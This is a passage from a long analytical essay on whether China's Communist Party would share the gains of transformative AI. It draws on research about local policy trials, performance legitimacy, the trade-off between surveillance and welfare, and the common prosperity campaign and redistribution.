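Household farming also began with local experiments, but these violated central policy. In late 1978, eighteen families in Xiaogang, a village in Anhui province, secretly agreed to divide their collective's land and farm it separately. The Central Committee repeated its ban on the practice in a draft document that December, but Wan Li, Anhui's Party secretary, let such experiments continue. *The Fundamental Institutions of China's Reforms and Development* (Xu 2011) describes how officials in Anhui argued that a failure in one isolated place would not hurt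 the rest of the province. Officials in Guangdong made the same case for the special economic zones. Harvests in Anhui rose, Deng praised the results in 1980, and the leadership then allowed household farming in poor and remote areas. In early 1982 it accepted the practice as socialist, and the rest of the country soon followed.

Anhui had tried much the same thing in 1961, after the famine. The provincial leader let households take charge of plots, and output recovered, but Mao ended the experiment the next year because he thought it led back to capitalism. The later trial also gave encouraging results, and it survived because by 1980 the people judging it cared more about grain than about collective ownership.

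### Why experiments worked for growth

The political scientist Sebastian Heilmann calls this system "experimentation under hierarchy." Local officials can try out policies, while the leadership can stop them and chooses which lessons to copy. In *Maximum Tinkering under Uncertainty* (2009), he attributes China's adaptability to an unusual combination of wide experimentation and long-term priorities.

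His earlier article, *Policy Experimentation in China's Economic Rise* (2008), found that trials promoted growth in sectors where political elites could benefit from supporting new kinds of private and foreign business. Trials largely failed to provide social goods, which would have needed active supervision by society as well as strict enforcement from Beijing. An income for every citizen from AI profits would be a social good, and officials would gain less from running a trial of it than from bringing a factory to town.

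In 2011, Xu called China a "regionally decentralized authoritarian" regime, in which the center appoints and promotes officials while local governments run most of the economy. Local governments accounted for nearly 70 percent of public spending in the early 2000s. China's regions are fairly self-contained, so one region's failed experiment does little damage elsewhere. The Soviet Union and Eastern Europe also tried reform by experiment before 1989, with miserable results. Khrushchev's decentralization of the late 1950s, for example, failed because the regions could not coordinate. Xu adds that a successful trial gives reformers something to show their opponents. He has since adopted a harsher name for the post-Mao regime, "regionally administered totalitarianism," according to China Books Review's *Totalitarian Gene* (2026).

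Yuen Yuen Ang, in *How China Escaped the Poverty Trap* (2016), prefers the term "directed improvisation." Leaders in Beijing told local officials what they had to do and what they must not do, and deliberately left the area in between vague. Officials improvised with whatever they had, which in the early years often meant asking relatives and acquaintances to invest. As markets grew, richer places replaced these personal methods with professional ones. Officials had a stake in the results because part of their pay depended on the revenue their offices brought in.

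In all three accounts Beijing sets the goal, and for most of the reform era the main goal was growth. An economy of farmers and factory workers could grow quickly only if a great many of them became more productive, so officials kept finding policies that also raised ordinary people's earnings.

### What Beijing learned from its trials

Wang and Yang used nearly 20,000 government documents to build a database of 633 policy trials that began between 1980 and 2020. It includes only trials that Beijing formally endorsed, so local ideas that were abandoned early are missing. Even so, only 54 percent of the trials led to national policies, which is evidence that the government pays some attention to the results.

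But the trials often made policies look better than they were. China's main economic planning agency says trial sites should be representative, yet in about 81 percent of trials the chosen places were richer on average than the places left out. In half the trials, the gap was statistically significant. Wang and Yang attribute nearly half of this bias to politics. Cities took part in more trials when their leaders had more to gain from promotion, and taking part in a successful trial was associated with a 22 percent higher chance of promotion. When a new minister took over, provinces where that minister had once worked received 29 percent more of the ministry's trials. Places with recent unrest were less likely to take part.

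Local leaders also put extra money into making trials succeed. Counties spent about 5 percent more in the policy area on trial, and Wang and Yang found no such increase elsewhere when the policy went national. Beijing didn't fully allow for such advantages. If a county's land revenue doubled during a trial for reasons unrelated to the policy, the policy became 2.9 percentage points more likely to go national. In the journal version of the study, Wang and Yang (2025) describe the central government as "not fully sophisticated" in interpreting trial outcomes.

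On average, a policy's effect on local growth was 74 percent smaller outside the trial sites. A policy that added one percentage point to growth in the trial counties would typically add about a quarter of a point elsewhere.

Choosing strong sites for trials can still make sense. *Fixed Effects as Generated Regressors* (2026), an econometrics paper that uses a trial of insurance against farming catastrophes as its example, points out that capable local governments are better at working out a policy's details, and other places can then learn from their experience. This could justify some of the bias in choosing sites, but it isn't a reason to take the results at face value. Wang and Yang do not estimate how China would have done without trials, and untested national policies might well have done more harm, as the Great Leap Forward did.

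Poorer places are most likely to suffer from a misleading trial. One long experiment let counties deal directly with their province over money, bypassing the city government. Richer counties gained and poorer ones did worse, and Wang and Yang estimate that a national rollout would have had a net effect of zero. Beijing avoided that mistake by never taking the policy national, but the trial had covered 1,246 counties and run for more than a decade by the time it ended in 2015. Policies that did go national helped places resembling the trial sites more than others, which tends to widen regional gaps. A trial of sharing AI wealth could mislead in the same way. The Party is testing its common prosperity policies in Zhejiang, one of the country's richest provinces.

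### Whether growth won promotions

Many economists believe that local officials pursued growth because they were competing for promotion. *Political Turnover and Economic Performance* (Hongbin Li and Li-An Zhou, 2005) found that provincial leaders from 1979 to 1995 were more likely to win promotion, and less likely to lose their posts, if their provinces grew faster. Xu warns that the same pattern could appear if Beijing sends people it already favors to fast-growing provinces. He thinks this is unlikely, partly because governors also improved their chances of promotion by outperforming their own predecessors, but he acknowledged in 2011 that no study had ruled it out.

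Victor Shih, Christopher Adolph and Mingxing Liu reached the opposite conclusion in *Getting Ahead in the Communist Party* (2012). They estimated the ranks of Central Committee members and found no evidence that strong growth raised an official's rank at any of the reform-era congresses they studied. Education, ties to top leaders and the revenue a province collected did matter. They concluded that promotions served the immediate needs of the regime and its leaders more than any broad goal such as growth.

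Both findings could be right if growth helps lower-level officials win promotion while connections and revenue matter more near the top. Luo and colleagues found that economic growth predicted promotion for the leaders of prefectures (the cities and surrounding districts that rank just below provinces) from 2004 to 2020, though the relationship weakened in later years. The revenue result weakens the case for optimism, because if leaders valued growth largely for the revenue it brought in, AI could provide that revenue with far fewer workers.

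Competition for promotion also discouraged officials from learning from one another. An official who copied a rival's policy risked adding to the rival's credit, so prefectures with similar economies often failed to learn from each other, even though they had the most to gain from it. Officials also pushed policies they had created themselves, and when a policy's creator left office, the rate at which other places adopted it fell by about 40 percent.

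### Experiments under Xi

New trials peaked at 76 in 2013, Xi's first full year in power, and had nearly halved by 2020. Wang and Yang attribute at least part of the decline to ministries taking direct control of their local offices, which made trials harder to coordinate.

Luo and colleagues see a broader change in what officials gain from taking initiative. They traced about 116,000 policies through 3.7 million documents from 2004 to 2020. Before 2013, an official who scored one standard deviation higher on policy innovation was about 8 percent more likely to win promotion. That advantage vanished within three years, while officials who quickly adopted central policies gained a similar advantage. Policies that Beijing had started or promoted rose from about 30 percent to 42 percent of a typical prefecture's policies, and local documents followed the central text about twice as closely.

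Industrial policies from the top suited local conditions less well, which Luo, Wang and Yang (2026) estimate reduced output by about 400 billion yuan. They cite wind farms built on central orders in provinces with little wind. By their rough estimate, the costs of centralization were more than four times its benefits.

In *Policy Experimentation under Pressure in Contemporary China*, Heffer and Schubert (2023) dispute the idea that experimentation declined. They examined more than 3,000 regulations that ten cities issued between 2010 and 2019 and found that a growing share authorized, called for or built on local experiments. They argue that experimenting, once optional, has become an obligation. Officials can now suffer for failing to act, for missing a target or for crossing a political line they didn't know existed. Many ask for authorization before they try anything.

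The two sides count different things. Wang and Yang count new trials that ministries coordinate, while Heffer and Schubert count references to experiments in city rules. Officials ordered to innovate might call a routine measure a pilot, which would raise Heffer and Schubert's count even if little new was happening. But Heffer and Schubert also did fieldwork on efforts to attract foreign investment in Foshan and Ganzhou, so their evidence is more than a word count. Officials' fear is also easier to document in interviews than in the punishment records. Luo and colleagues found no link between how innovative an official was and the chance of a corruption investigation.

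These counts all end by 2020, but they suggest that a Party deciding how to use AI would get fewer unwelcome surprises from local governments. A central decision to share AI's benefits would spread quickly, since a new central policy now reaches nearly three times as many prefectures within three years as it did before 2013. A bad decision would spread just as fast, and Beijing would have fewer local alternatives to compare it with.

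### Pragmatism when growth needs few workers

The communes' failure left the state short of grain, so leaders could not ignore it. Letting families keep their surplus solved both the state's problem and the families'. In an economy where AI did most of the work, a family's poverty would barely affect production. Leaders would learn of it if they chose to measure it or if people protested, but not from a fall in output.

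Growth would also become a poor way to judge officials. If automated factories and data centers produced most of a province's growth, its governor's record would depend mainly on where Beijing had allowed companies to build them. The leadership might then reward officials for maintaining public order, or reward obedience even more than it does now.

The Party could also reward officials for raising household incomes, which supports the optimist's case. Payments are easy to count, and Xu argues that Chinese officials, who face no voters, respond strongly to the criteria their superiors set. But he also warns that competition between regions can do harm when officials have several conflicting tasks, such as limiting inequality and keeping order, because they neglect some of those tasks. The leaders would also have to choose household income as the target, and their pragmatism about methods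 gives no reason to expect that they would.

Leaders have tolerated local initiative partly because they needed it. According to a profile of Xu by the Institute for New Economic Thinking, even a leader who wants growth and reform depends on millions of bureaucrats to work out how to achieve them. AI that could do much of their work would weaken this reason for letting them experiment.

Local trials help a government correct mistakes when it can start small, watch what happens and reverse the policy. This method suits decisions about the size of a public payment. One county could pay every adult 2,000 yuan a month for two years, and Beijing could compare it with neighboring counties. But people in the county could still find work, and the rest of the country would still need workers, so the trial would not show what happens when workers are no longer needed, which is the condition that matters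 most.

Other decisions about AI do not suit trials. Testing police robots in one county cannot show what would happen if the whole country handed its security forces over to machines, or if one small group gained control of the most capable systems. The people who might have reversed such a decision could lose the power to do so. Xu's explanation for China's success with experiments requires failures to stay within one region, but these failures would spread beyond it. A good result also does not guarantee that a policy will spread. Heffer and Schubert note that Beijing halted election experiments in Sichuan despite widespread popular support.

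An optimist can reply that the Party could presumably give up the link between work and income, because it has already given up a principle it valued just as much. Collective farming was close to the center of its economic doctrine in 1978, and six years later it had almost disappeared. China's constitution includes the socialist principle of paying people according to their work, but Marxists always expected abundance to make that principle obsolete.

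The precedent is good evidence that doctrine alone would not stop the Party, but weaker evidence about whether the Party would want to pay people who no longer worked. Household farming tightened the link between work and income by ending the collectives' equal pay. It also paid for itself, which a permanent income for people without jobs would not do. The change was also slow. The first Anhui trial showed in 1961 what household farming could do, but villagers then waited almost two decades, until after Mao's death, for leaders willing to act on it.

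## Performance legitimacy as a reason to share

The second cause in premise 3 is the need for performance legitimacy. If leaders hold power partly because people accept them, and people accept them because life keeps improving, then even a leader who didn't care about anyone's welfare would have to keep improving people's lives.

### Why people accept a government

People accept a government's right to rule on different grounds. Electoral legitimacy comes from winning an election, after which even voters on the losing side usually accept that the winner may govern. Ideological legitimacy comes from belief in a doctrine, such as the claim that only a Communist party can lead society to communism. Nationalist legitimacy comes from seeing the government as the country's defender. Performance legitimacy comes from results like higher incomes, safe streets and working hospitals. Someone who obeys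 a government only out of fear of the police does not accept its right to rule, though an outsider may be unable to tell the difference.

The Harvard political scientist Elizabeth Perry, in *Is the Chinese Communist Regime Legitimate?*, argues that good results produce support, which is weaker than legitimacy. The sociologist Max Weber, whose categories many scholars start from, asked why people accept some governments even when results are bad. Support that depends on growth would not last through bad results. The distinction affects the forecast of how the Party would use transformative AI, because leaders who had only support would have to keep producing good results for as long as they needed that support.

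Perry attributes the performance account of Communist rule in China to the sociologist Dingxin Zhao, among others. As she summarizes it, that rule survives only because of economic growth since Mao and the country's growing influence abroad, so a long run of bad results could end it. She also describes an older Chinese version of the idea, the Mandate of Heaven, which tied a ruler's legitimacy to his concern for the people's welfare.

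Economic success can also weaken an authoritarian government. In *The Third Wave*, the political scientist Samuel Huntington studied the many countries that became democracies in the 1970s and 1980s. Their authoritarian governments had come to depend on performance, and lost support when their economies failed. But he also lists the rapid growth of the 1960s among the causes of their fall, because it raised living standards and education. He calls this problem the performance dilemma. People who have gained a lot expect more, and some of what they want is political. In South Korea, economic growth had filled the universities, and their students and graduates helped force the military-backed government to accept free presidential elections in 1987.

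Andrew Nathan reports in *The dictator's two dilemmas*, published in The Strategist, that people with traditional values saw their government as more legitimate, and people with liberal democratic values were more critical of it, in most of the Asian countries surveyed. A government that pursues growth also modernizes society, which weakens the traditional values that supported its legitimacy.

The Party has sources of legitimacy besides performance. In 2015 Wang Qishan, who was running its anti-corruption campaign, told foreign visitors that the Party's legitimacy came from history and the people's choice, and according to Perry he did not mention results. In *Identity, procedures and performance*, von Soest and Grauvogel compared experts' assessments of 98 states between 1991 and 2010. Closed authoritarian governments mostly based their claims to legitimacy on a founding story, an ideology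 or the person of the leader. All the governments also claimed success in providing welfare and security, whether or not anything had improved.

### How the Party responds to discontent

According to the argument for continued sharing, the Party will keep spreading gains because it fears unrest and broad gains in living standards reduce unrest. This conclusion also requires that sharing serves the leaders better than other ways of preventing unrest. Gerschewski (2013), in *The three pillars of stability*, attributes the stability of autocracies to legitimation, repression and co-optation (giving people benefits in return for their support). A government that finds one of the three hard to sustain can try to rely more on the others.

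The Party has often behaved as though it needs consent. During the 1990s, villagers protested, sometimes violently, against the taxes and fees that local officials charged them. Beijing first restricted the fees, then lowered the agricultural tax, and abolished it from the start of 2006. *Understanding CCP Resilience* (Cunningham, Saich and Turiel, 2020) describes surveys that show some effect on opinion. The share of respondents who said local officials imposed illegal taxes and fees fell, unevenly, from 41 percent in 2003 to 23 percent in 2016. The tax was fairly cheap to give up, since industry and trade by then brought in far more revenue.

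Health insurance cost much more. In the early 2000s, people in poorer rural areas had little access to insurance or welfare, and many observers wondered whether rural resentment would threaten the Party. Cunningham and colleagues write that a significant group of leaders shared this concern. After Hu Jintao and Wen Jiabao took charge, the share of Chinese people with health insurance rose from 43 percent in 2006 to 95 percent in 2011. Central government spending on the countryside and farming reached nearly 3 trillion yuan in 2011, ten times the 2004 level.

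These cases are consistent with the Party needing people's consent, because the benefits went to people who had protested or might soon. They are also consistent with it needing their labor, since healthy villagers work better. Smaller concessions continued under Xi. In 2022, Freedom House, an American organization that tracks political rights, found that protesters had won concessions from companies and local officials (The Washington Times, 2022).

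But fear of unrest also leads to spending on control. Chinese localities tend to spend more on digital surveillance after a large number of protests, especially violent ones, and the protesters' demands make no significant difference. Evidence that the Party fears unrest therefore doesn't by itself show that it will share.

### Whether support follows living standards

The surveys in *Understanding CCP Resilience* are the best evidence for the second step. Interviewers questioned more than 31,000 people in person over eight rounds from 2003 to 2016. Satisfaction with the central government rose from 86 to 93 percent, and satisfaction with township governments, the lowest level, rose from 44 to 70 percent. Satisfaction grew more among poorer and inland residents than among richer and coastal ones.

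Cunningham and colleagues then found that satisfaction was higher in places that spent a larger share of the local budget on education, health and welfare, had better roads, and had a smaller income gap between city and countryside. Once they accounted for these three features, the differences in satisfaction by income and region largely disappeared. This is a correlation, but it suggests that people reward a government for services and narrower gaps as well as for growth, which the optimist's case depends on.

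However, respondents may have been afraid to answer honestly. Researchers checked for this in 2020 with two online surveys of about 2,000 people each. Asked directly, about 94 percent said they supported Xi. The researchers also ran a list experiment, which hides each person's answer. People in one randomly chosen group see three harmless statements and report only how many they agree with, not which ones. Another group sees the same three plus a statement of support for Xi. If, for example, people in the first group agree with 1.5 statements on average and those in the second with 2.2, then about 70 percent of people agree with the extra statement.

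In the list experiment, support for Xi was between 65 and 70 percent, and just over half of respondents thought China's system of government was best. Fear of repression would keep nearly 40 percent from joining a protest, far more than admitted this when asked directly. True support could be lower still if some people worried about online surveillance even when answering indirectly. However, earlier list experiments found less concealment, and one found none.

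Concealment distorts the comparisons over time less. In 2003, more than half of respondents told interviewers they were dissatisfied with their township government, so people evidently felt able to criticize local officials. If people concealed about as much in 2016 as in 2003, concealment would not explain why satisfaction rose most among the poor. Support for the Party seems to be real and to respond to living conditions, though it is lower than people report when asked directly. But fear already keeps a large minority from protesting, so the Party has never depended on consent alone.

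### The test of slower growth

If the Party's position required broad and continuing gains, a long slowdown should either endanger that position or push the Party to share more. China has had such a slowdown since its property market began to fall in 2021, which reduced the value of the homes where families kept much of their wealth.

People in China came to see their society as much less fair. Mazzocco and Kennedy, in *Is It Me or the Economic System?*, present surveys by the sociologist Martin Whyte, the economist Scott Rozelle and their colleagues. In 2004, 62 percent of respondents agreed that effort is always rewarded in China, but by 2023 only 28 percent did. The earlier respondents mostly attributed poverty to a lack of ability, effort or education, while those in 2023 most often blamed unequal opportunity. People at every income level were also more likely than before to say that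 their family's economic situation had worsened.

Some of this change could come from the method, because the earlier surveys used interviewers and the 2023 surveys were online. The strict Covid lockdowns of 2022 were also recent and may have affected the answers. In *Chinese Public Broadly Confident in China's Economy*, Dong, Kafura and colleagues found a more optimistic public in the spring of 2025. People can expect the national economy to do well and still doubt that their own effort will be rewarded.

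Protests increased as well. Freedom House's *China Dissent Monitor 2025* (2025) counted 5,343 in 2025, 44 percent more than in 2024. Its *China Dissent Monitor 2026* (2026) counted only 846 in the second quarter of 2026, down 45 percent from a year earlier, but attributes much of the fall to censorship. In February 2026 China's internet regulator had ordered social media platforms to remove or hide content that "incites negative feelings." Homeowners led the most protests, often in disputes with their building management companies, and workers came second.

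None of this has put the Party's rule in obvious danger. Whyte and his colleagues do not expect major instability. Mazzocco and Kennedy think open challenges are unlikely because they are risky, and discontented people will more often stop working hard, try to avoid attention or leave the country. The leadership has continued to refuse large cash handouts.

China's leaders can apparently tolerate a good deal of public disappointment. To stay in power, they need enough people to be unwilling or unable to act together, which is a much lower standard than broad contentment. The slowdown was a mild test, though, because the economy kept growing and most people still had work. If AI left hundreds of millions of people without wages, the pressure on the leaders would be far greater.

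### What AI would do to the value of consent

AI could make it cheap to give everyone a comfortable income. Cunningham and colleagues found that people judge the government mostly by changes in their own material lives, so high growth figures would be a poor substitute for that income. An unemployed accountant in Wuhan would not feel better off just because data centers had doubled national output. As long as people like her could threaten the Party, it would have a strong reason to pay them, much as oil states have paid for welfare when they feared revolt. It might also have to keep raising the payment. Harvard Kennedy School's summary of *Understanding CCP Resilience* warns that people used to rising living standards expect them to keep rising.

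AI could also reduce the cost of surveillance and coercion. In *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2020), the political scientist Xu Xu (not the economist Xu who writes about China's regional experiments) explains why that might reduce sharing. Dictators usually don't know who their committed opponents are, because people hide their views. A successful protest needs committed organizers and a larger number of mildly unhappy followers. A government that cannot identify the organizers can still win over the followers with public goods that benefit everyone, such as clinics and welfare. Once it can identify the organizers through surveillance, arresting them is cheaper than providing those goods.

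Xu Xu tested this theory using the Golden Shield, a police surveillance system that China built in stages. The first stage consisted mainly of population databases, identity tracking and internet monitoring, and some places completed it by 2005, before the rest. Security spending rose more in counties that had the system than in those that did not, by 3.6 to 11.6 percent depending on the method. Welfare and farm spending grew more slowly in the counties that had it, while education spending showed no clear difference. The combined shortfall was about 60 percent larger than the extra security spending, so the cost of the police does not fully explain it. In a later stage, about 660 pilot districts and counties installed street cameras, and the number of political prisoners there almost doubled relative to other counties.

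The welfare result covers only the two years after the first stage, and places that finished early may have differed from the rest in unmeasured ways. Welfare spending kept growing in the counties with surveillance, but more slowly. Beijing was extending health insurance to most of the countryside while it was building the Golden Shield. At most, surveillance in that period made the Party somewhat less generous, and the system did not yet use much AI.

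Cheaper sharing doesn't guarantee that a ruler will share, because AI could reduce the cost of control even more. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a comfortable income for everyone costs 20 percent of national output today, and that effective control of the population costs 5 percent but carries a serious risk of failure. A ruler who wants only to stay in power might choose a mixture of the two. Now suppose that AI reduces the cost of the income to 2 percent and the cost of control to 0.1 percent, and makes control reliable. Sharing would cost a tenth of what it did, but with control at a fiftieth of its former cost, the same ruler would have little reason to pay for sharing as well.

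Some international evidence suggests that severe repression weakens the exchange of benefits for obedience. In more than 45 non-democratic states between 1984 and 1999, governments generally adjusted economic benefits and political rights according to the threat of revolt, but this bargain tended to break down in military and highly repressive dictatorships.

Better information could also change who receives benefits. Di expects the most alarming groups to get the largest subsidies, but Xu Xu's theory implies that their leaders would go to jail instead, because committed opponents cost more to buy off than to imprison. Governments can use information to punish people economically. In Venezuela, Hugo Chávez's government circulated a list of several million voters who had tried to remove him from office, and those voters' earnings then fell by about 5 percent. A government that paid every citizen's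 income could impose a far harsher penalty by withholding it.

Surveillance may work less well than these predictions assume. In *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?*, Chen and Zhan report that monitoring in China makes people comply more in everyday life, but that the effect fades as they get used to it and reassess the risks. In Xu Xu's data, the gap in political prisoners between counties with surveillance cameras and other counties had closed by 2017. The police may have already arrested most of the active dissidents, or dissidents may have learned to hide. If people kept finding ways around surveillance, the Party would still need their consent.

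### Whether a secure Party would relax

OscarD suggests that leaders whom nobody could overthrow might tolerate more dissent. Communist Bulgaria is a partial precedent. Xu Xu recounts that its security service replaced mass repression with surveillance and targeted arrests once it had detailed information about individuals. Most Bulgarians then had less to fear from the police, although they were no freer to oppose the government.

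OscarD cautions that entrenched authoritarian governments have rarely relaxed, but does not count cases. A proper count would be hard to make because no past government has been as secure as the argument requires. China's recent history supports the caveat. Satisfaction with the central government was above 90 percent in most survey rounds after 2005, and the Party faced no organized rival. Yet *Xi Jinping's Surveillance State*, by Deng, Demes and Chen, describes growing suppression of civil rights and intensifying mass surveillance from late 2012 to 2020. Leaders who see no unrest cannot easily tell whether people are content or afraid, so they have little reason to find out by loosening control. AI that revealed what people thought could remove some of that uncertainty. The leaders might then relax, or they might discover more enemies than they had expected.

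Even if the Party relaxed, it might not share. A secure leadership could tolerate insulting jokes and small demonstrations because they no longer threatened it, and it could ignore demands for money for the same reason.

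## Common prosperity and the limits of redistribution

The third cause in premise 3 is the Party's commitment to common prosperity. A leadership that believed it should share wealth might do so even if it had nothing to fear from the public. If the commitment is real, AI would threaten it less than it threatens the other causes, because the commitment doesn't depend on the Party needing people's work or consent.

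### From Mao's collectives to Xi's speech

The phrase "common prosperity" predates the reform era. Dunford traces the idea to 1953 in *The Chinese Path to Common Prosperity*, and the Japan Economic Foundation says the term first appeared when the Party was nationalizing urban firms and moving farmers into collectives. People were supposed to prosper together because they owned the land and factories together. Xi has described the result as egalitarianism at a low level of income.

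Deng kept the phrase "common prosperity" but put growth first, letting some people and regions get rich before others. In 1985 he said the reforms would have failed if they led to polarization between rich and poor. According to Dunford, Deng expected public property to prevent that, but inequality rose sharply as private capital grew. In 1999 the government began to address the gaps between regions and between city and countryside.

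Xi has used the term since he took office in late 2012, as Pei (2021) notes in *The Origins and Implications of Xi Jinping's "Common Prosperity" Agenda*, and he put it on the Central Committee's agenda in October 2020. He gave his main speech on the subject in August 2021. The Party journal Qiushi published excerpts that October and an English version, Xi's *Making Solid Progress Toward Common Prosperity* (2022), a few months later. Xi set goals for three dates:

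- By 2025, gaps in income and consumption would gradually narrow.
- By 2035, everyone would have fair access to basic public services.
- By mid-century, China would "basically" achieve common prosperity, with the remaining gaps in "an appropriate range."

Xi didn't say how large a gap "an appropriate range" would allow, so nobody can hold the leadership to it. He also advised against numerical targets for the countryside like those of the campaign against extreme poverty. That campaign had a poverty line and a deadline, so anyone could see whether officials had missed the target.

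In the same speech, Xi called common prosperity an essential requirement of socialism, said it would strengthen the foundations of the Party's long-term rule, and argued that a more advanced economy needs better workers, so their skills and incomes must rise. These reasons correspond fairly closely to the three motives for sharing: concern for welfare, the need for consent and the need for labor. The speech doesn't show which matters most to him, but transformative AI would remove the need for labor.

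### Primary, secondary and tertiary distribution

Party documents divide the distribution of income into three kinds. Primary distribution is what people and firms receive from the market as wages, profits, rent and interest. In secondary distribution, the government changes those incomes through taxes, social insurance and public transfers, for example when a public insurance fund pays part of a cook's hospital bill. Tertiary distribution consists of donations from companies and rich people, such as a technology billionaire paying for a school library.

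The Party wants to achieve common prosperity mainly through what people earn before taxes and transfers, rather than through redistribution. In *The Correct Understanding of Major Theoretical and Practical Problems of China's Development* (2022), an address to economic policymakers in December 2021, Xi called for wages to make up a larger share of primary income and for policy to put employment first. *Understanding common prosperity through China's new five-year blueprint*, an explainer from the state news agency Xinhua, rejects a "redistribution-first model" and calls employment the linchpin of income distribution.

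If AI did most of the work, primary distribution would give most income to whoever owned the machines. Raising wages would not help people without jobs. Spreading income more widely would depend mostly on secondary distribution, which Xi has been wary of expanding. In the August speech he said that even when China is richer, it must avoid "the idleness-breeding trap of welfarism."

In December he went further, saying that populist governments in Latin America had supported "lazy people" with unearned incomes until their public finances could no longer bear the cost. He also warned that governments cannot cut benefits once they have raised them. He said the state should provide basic education, medical care, care for the elderly and housing, and protect people in difficulty, without encouraging anyone to expect much more.

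### What the government did

The measures that attracted most attention in 2021 targeted companies. In November 2020, regulators had stopped the financial firm Ant Group from selling shares to the public, and in April 2021 they fined its affiliate Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan for abusing its market position. In July the government banned for-profit tutoring in the main school subjects, which destroyed most of a large industry. Officials wanted to spare families the expense and children the extra hours. Families that stopped paying for lessons saved money, though richer ones could still hire a private tutor.

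Technology companies pledged billions of dollars to charity after the August speech, Quartz reported. Alibaba and Tencent each promised 100 billion yuan. Together, their pledges would amount to a single payment of about 140 yuan for each of China's 1.4 billion people. A commentator for CSIS, a Washington think tank, thought such spending was unlikely to affect overall inequality. By December, Xi was warning against "forced donations."

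Zhejiang, the coastal province where Alibaba has its headquarters, became the "demonstration zone" for common prosperity in May 2021. City incomes there were 1.96 times rural incomes in 2021 and 1.81 times in 2025, according to the Greek journalist Βασιλούδης, in *H Κίνα μειώνει το χάσμα εισοδήματος*. But the national ratio fell at least as quickly, from 2.50 in 2021 to 2.34 in 2024, according to official figures. The pilot may therefore have added little to a trend already under way.

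The clearest cash transfer came in 2025, when the government introduced a national childcare subsidy of 3,600 yuan a year for each child under three. Parents receive it whether or not they work. The leadership wants more births and was willing to pay households directly to get them, although 300 yuan a month covers only a small part of the cost of raising a child.

The five-year plan for 2026–2030 makes broader commitments. It is the first top-level policy document with a dedicated plan to raise household incomes, according to Caixin's *China Targets Income Growth to Rebalance Its Economy* (2026). The government also aims to significantly increase household consumption as a share of the economy (CGTN, 2026), and seven of the plan's 20 main indicators concern people's livelihoods (Xinhua, *China to advance common prosperity for all during 15th Five-Year Plan period*, 2026).

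Some of the commitments, including higher basic pensions and wider social insurance, would move money to households. Many of the others concern work. Under the plan, officials are to expand vocational training, promote collective wage bargaining and ensure that every household with nobody in work gets at least one job. A wage blueprint from July 2026 takes the same approach to inequality caused by AI, as Li (2026) reports in *China targets wage reform to shield labour market from AI disruptions*.

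### How much the state redistributes

Economists measure redistribution by comparing the Gini index before and after taxes and government benefits. Lustig and Wang did this for China in *The Impact of Taxes and Transfers on Income Inequality*, using data from the mid-2010s. They estimated household incomes before taxes and benefits, subtracted taxes, including those built into prices, and added pensions, cash assistance, subsidies and the value of public schooling and health care. According to the Center for Global Development's summary, the Gini was 54 before these adjustments and 8 points lower after them.

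Across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, taxes and transfers lower the average from 47.3 to 32.4, according to China Daily. The national figures below come from Sustainable Governance Indicators' *Redistribution Effect*.

| | Gini before | Gini after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 54 | 46 | 15% |
| OECD average | 47.3 | 32.4 | 32% |
| Finland | | | 47% |
| Germany | | | 42% |
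| Japan | | | 33% |
| United Kingdom | | | 28% |

The real difference is probably larger, because Lustig and Wang counted the value of schools and clinics, which especially benefit poorer families, while the OECD average covers only disposable income. Even on these figures, China is about 7 points above the OECD average before redistribution and almost 14 points above it afterward. Roughly half of the final gap comes from rich countries redistributing more.

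China looks more ordinary next to countries at its own income level. *From Poverty Reduction to Common Prosperity*, from the Chinese business school CKGSB, compares its redistribution with that of Chile and Mexico, and the Center for Global Development finds that Brazil redistributes more. An estimate based on a 2018 household survey puts China's redistribution higher, at 10.3 points, which is around the median for upper-middle-income countries. The Party has built a middling welfare state for a country as rich as China. This is less than one would expect from a party whose first concern was equality, though it doesn't show indifference.

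Lustig and Wang found that China's taxes and transfers reduce inequality overall but widen the gap between urban and rural incomes, largely because rural pensions are so low.

The effect is modest partly because of the size and type of China's taxes. Shi, writing for the same business school, puts taxes and social insurance contributions together at 23 percent of GDP in 2024. The OECD average was 33.9 percent in 2023, though the American figure was only 25.2. According to an IMF text quoted in People's Pundit Daily (2018), personal income tax brought in about 5 percent of China's government revenue, against 25 percent in the OECD. That figure is old, but the difference is large. The difference matters because an income tax can charge the rich a higher rate, whereas taxes on purchases weigh more heavily on poor people, who spend most of what they earn.

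Household consumption was 38.8 percent of China's GDP in 2020, compared with 68 percent in the United States and 64 percent in Britain, according to Caixin. China's share is low partly because companies keep an unusually large share of national income as profit, and partly because people save heavily for illness and old age, expecting little help from the state. In a staff report on China, the IMF (2026) called the government's recent steps to raise demand insufficient for the size of the problem.

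Caixin also reports that the real incomes of low-income households grew by only 1.4 percent a year from 2018 to 2023. The pandemic accounts for some of the slowdown. Still, the common prosperity campaign was launched during those years, and a serious effort to protect the poor from the slowdown should have noticeably raised the figure.

### What hukou withholds

Benefits also depend on where a person's household is registered, which a national average doesn't show. A welder from rural Henan, for example, may work in Shanghai for ten years without getting a Shanghai hukou (household registration). He pays taxes when he shops there, but he can't claim the city's minimum living allowance. His daughter may struggle to get a place in a local public school, and she will probably have to return to Henan to take the university entrance exam. When he is old, he may have only a village pension.

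Chinese leaders acknowledge the problem. In the August speech Xi promised further hukou reform and better schooling for migrants' children, and the World Bank's joint report with a State Council research center called for better social protection for migrant workers. Full reform would help the wider economy too. Observatorio Global UDLAP's *How China's Economy Can Pivot to Consumption-led Growth* summarizes IMF research finding that granting migrants urban status could raise consumption by 0.6 percent of GDP. A wider package including fairer taxes could raise it by about 4 percent of GDP over five years.

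Local governments pay for most services, so a city that registers a million migrants has to fund services for a million more people. If AI made the central government much richer, it could cover that cost, so an optimist can reasonably see hukou as a funding problem. But the Party has given different citizens different levels of benefits for decades, and it has the records and offices to continue. An income "for every citizen" could easily be much smaller in a Gansu village than in Shanghai.

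### Three readings of the campaign

Some observers think common prosperity is a sincere long-term goal. The political scientists Gallagher and Bulman discussed its prospects in ChinaFile's *Xi Jinping Says He Wants to Spread China's Wealth More Equitably*, about 18 months after Xi began to promote it. Mary Gallagher observed that the slogan by then seemed to matter much less in policymaking. The argument for sincerity in that exchange was that redistribution had already gone further than many people appreciated, through a substantial anti-poverty campaign and a substantial transfer of state-firm shares to support pensions, and that tight budgets had prevented major changes in 2022.

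The 2026 income plan is some further evidence for this reading, because a leadership that only wanted a slogan could have dropped it. A goal set for mid-century is harder to judge, because Xi would be 97 in 2050 and most of the work would fall to successors whose views nobody knows.

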